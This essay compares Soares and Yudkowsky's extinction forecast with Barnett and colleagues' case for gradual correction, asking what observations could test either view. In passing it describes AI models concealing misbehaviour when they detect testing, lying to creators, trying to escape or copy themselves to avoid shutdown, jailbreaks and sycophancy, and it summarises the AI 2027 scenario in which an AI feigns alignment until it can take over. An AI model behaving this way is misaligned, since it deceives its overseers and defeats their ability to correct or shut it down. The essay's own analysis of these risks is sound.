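Soares and Yudkowsky consider friendly conversation very weak evidence that an AI is kind, because companies repeatedly train their models until they sound friendly. A deeply kind model and one with strange drives would both learn to talk that way. They also write in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that acting nice 95 per cent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 per cent nice.

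Barnett and colleagues answer that we could say the same of anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we know a great deal about why people bake for their colleagues, whereas an AI behaves well after developers have adjusted its parameters until it does.

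Soares and Yudkowsky prefer to look at edge cases, meaning strange or high-pressure situations where the two kinds of model should behave differently. This is a real test, but if misbehaviour makes alien drives more probable, good behaviour must make them less probable. With the invented figures from the blackmail example, a model has a 70 per cent chance of passing if its drives are alien and a 95 per cent chance if niceness is easy. One pass therefore favours niceness by only about 1.4 to 1, but ten independent passes would favour it by about 21 to 1.

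The calculation fails if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Soares and Yudkowsky warn that such a model might hide its worrying behaviour while keeping the underlying tendency. Passing would then be about equally probable on both theories, so it would give little evidence for either.

That is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, because misbehaviour supports it while good behaviour by a clever enough model doesn't count against it. Soares and Yudkowsky could reduce this problem by stating in advance how capable a model must be before its good behaviour stops counting, and which results from weaker models they would accept as evidence against the theory.

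### What can weak systems show about strong ones?

The book's defenders have a better reply to the demand for evidence. In the forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues, one participant argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can be a good reason to expect it. If a theory predicts little evidence before the catastrophe, the lack of evidence hardly counts against it.

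But it doesn't support the theory either, so the forecast is only as probable as the argument for it. If an argument has five independent steps that are each 90 per cent likely, the probability that all of them hold is 59 per cent, the same figure as for Russell's argument. That would be terrifying, but the website makes a stronger claim than that everyone will probably die. S.K. notes that a 20 per cent chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence, even if the other 80 per cent were utopia. So the case for a ban can hold without the certainty that the book's title expresses and the forecast requires.

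Soares and Yudkowsky argue that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous. They compare AI companies to OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan* carried passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate relied on sensors fitted to the hull to warn of danger. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull's strain. Nobody treated this as an emergency, and on 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard.

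This is a good reply to people who think that monitoring alone makes AI safe. But the *Titan* did give a warning before it imploded, and engineers with a better theory could have understood it. If AI is similar, someone who understands it well enough should be able to say in advance which readings would be warnings. Soares and Yudkowsky think nobody understands it that well yet, which is a reason for caution but also a reason to doubt any confident forecast, including theirs.

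### Would gradual correction be any easier to refute?

Barnett and colleagues object that the book offers a "stark binary choice" between solving alignment and extinction, with no room for muddling through. Soares and Yudkowsky also allow for a third possibility, that nobody builds a superintelligence. Their fifth step leads them to rule out a future in which people build one with imperfect methods, correct its faults as they appear, and survive. This outcome resembles the one missing from Russell's list.

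Barnett and colleagues expect something like this outcome. They argue that AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. During that stage, developers can notice and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. *IABIED Book Review* distinguishes critics who think superintelligence is impossible or very far off from those who expect it soon but believe alignment is easy enough. Only the second group needs gradual correction to work on a superintelligence.

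The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 doesn't test the forecast, because Soares and Yudkowsky also expect developers to be able to correct systems that are too weak to resist. Those corrections are about equally probable whether the forecast is right or wrong. Evidence from the stage between such systems and superhuman AI would be more informative. Developers could check whether a fix that worked on one model still works on a more capable successor without further repair.

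Optimists can also make their forecast fit bad news. If a model misbehaves, they can count a patch as another success for gradual correction, or say that developers are still working on one. To make the forecast testable, they would have to name a fault and a date by which developers will have removed it. Obvious candidates would be sycophancy and *jailbreaking*, in which users find wording that makes a model break its rules. Soares and Yudkowsky write that no company has managed to prevent jailbreaking. They also complain, in *Will there be warning shots?*, that sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely publicised cases of psychosis and suicide.

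Some evidence about sycophancy favours the optimists. S.K. cites an investigation from that August in which Kimi K2, a Chinese model, encouraged users' delusions least often of the models tested. Its makers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own critiques, not on pleasing users. If its training explains the result, developers can reduce sycophancy by changing what they reward.

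The most important test of gradual correction is whether it works on a superintelligence. If it fails and everyone dies, nobody will be left to see that Barnett and colleagues were wrong, whereas survivors could see that the forecast in Soares and Yudkowsky's book was wrong.

### What would change their minds?

The table sets out how each side treats some possible observations. Where it says "not stated", they give no threshold.

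| Observation | Soares and Yudkowsky | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are friendly in ordinary use | Very weak evidence | Evidence against the book |
| Models misbehave in strange situations | Supports alien drives | Human-like, rare and correctable |
| Models behave well in strange situations | Should count against them; how many results they would need is not stated | Fits their view |
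| People catch AIs plotting to kill everyone | Fits their view | Would count against them, by implication; how many cases is not stated |
| AI jumps at once from controllable to unstoppable | Fits their view | Would undermine their case, by implication; how fast is not stated |
| AI becomes more capable slowly | Makes little difference | Fits their view |
| People live with a superintelligence built by current methods | Refutes the forecast; after how long is not stated | Fits their view |

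The row on slow progress is based on an analogy in the book, in which Soares and Yudkowsky imagine people enslaving young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once they are fully mature they will all look at one another and then roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that, because dragons don't exist, nobody knows how the speed of a dragon's growth affects its safety.

Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that the sceptics wouldn't change their minds in time either. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and Soares and Yudkowsky describe the response as "a collective shrug". They add that an unmistakable warning may never come, since the damage an AI does doesn't grow in proportion to its progress towards superintelligence.

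Sceptics have sometimes said how much a specific finding would change their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI, the most useful question, according to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, was whether an evaluation group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it did, the sceptics would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a serious concession that would still leave them far below the worried group. Another researcher said that an AI would have to take control of a data centre to change his or her mind.

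Reports of misbehaviour also need checking before either side uses them. *Preparing for a warning shot* mentions the suspicion that some AI researchers exaggerate ambiguous results because they believe the danger is great. Companies have an incentive to play such results down. Both sides could reduce the problem by agreeing on a test, and on what each result would mean, before anyone runs it.

### A scenario with dates

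*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to grade than the book because it gives dates and quantities for the development of a series of AI systems at an imaginary company called OpenBrain. The story in the book's second part is one possible scenario, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* observes, so wrong details in the story would not count against the book's forecast.

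In S.K.'s summary of the scenario, Agent-0 comes out in mid-2025, and its successors remain well behaved up to Agent-2. Agent-3 acquires the wrong goals, but nobody notices because researchers can't read its reasoning. Agent-4 turns against its makers. When they find evidence of this, the company's leaders must decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race ahead, and the AI pretends to be aligned until it is ready to take over. In the other they shut Agent-4 down and humanity survives, although the scenario acknowledges that this requires optimistic technical assumptions.

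Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and updated their work in July. Their main measure is a pace score, which divides the time progress took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. If the scenario has AI reaching 80 per cent on a test after 12 months and real systems take 18, the pace is 12/18, or 67 per cent. In February, they put the overall pace on measurable quantities at roughly 65 per cent. At that pace, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three years and one month.

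This result counts against the scenario's dates, and even more heavily against anyone who had expected AI to stop improving. But it tests how fast AI is becoming more capable, and Barnett and colleagues can accept rapid progress without expecting it to kill anyone. The scenario's two endings also share every event before the leaders' decision, so any observation about those events is equally probable whichever ending would follow. Even a pace of 100 per cent would therefore be no evidence for extinction over survival.

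One of the scenario's assumptions does affect its ending. S.K. quotes its authors as admitting that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason mostly in honest, readable English. Misaligned goals would then be much easier to notice, and they say their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Researchers can check this before any catastrophe by testing whether a model's written reasoning reveals the real causes of its actions. Soares and Yudkowsky would benefit greatly from committing to a few predictions like this one.

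The AI Futures Project's later dates may become harder to grade if governments follow its advice. In July 2026, the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments did so, most of the scenario's remaining events would come late or not at all, and the group could fairly say that policy had changed the outcome. It could make that claim checkable by publishing, before any such policy takes effect, the dates it would expect with and without the policy.
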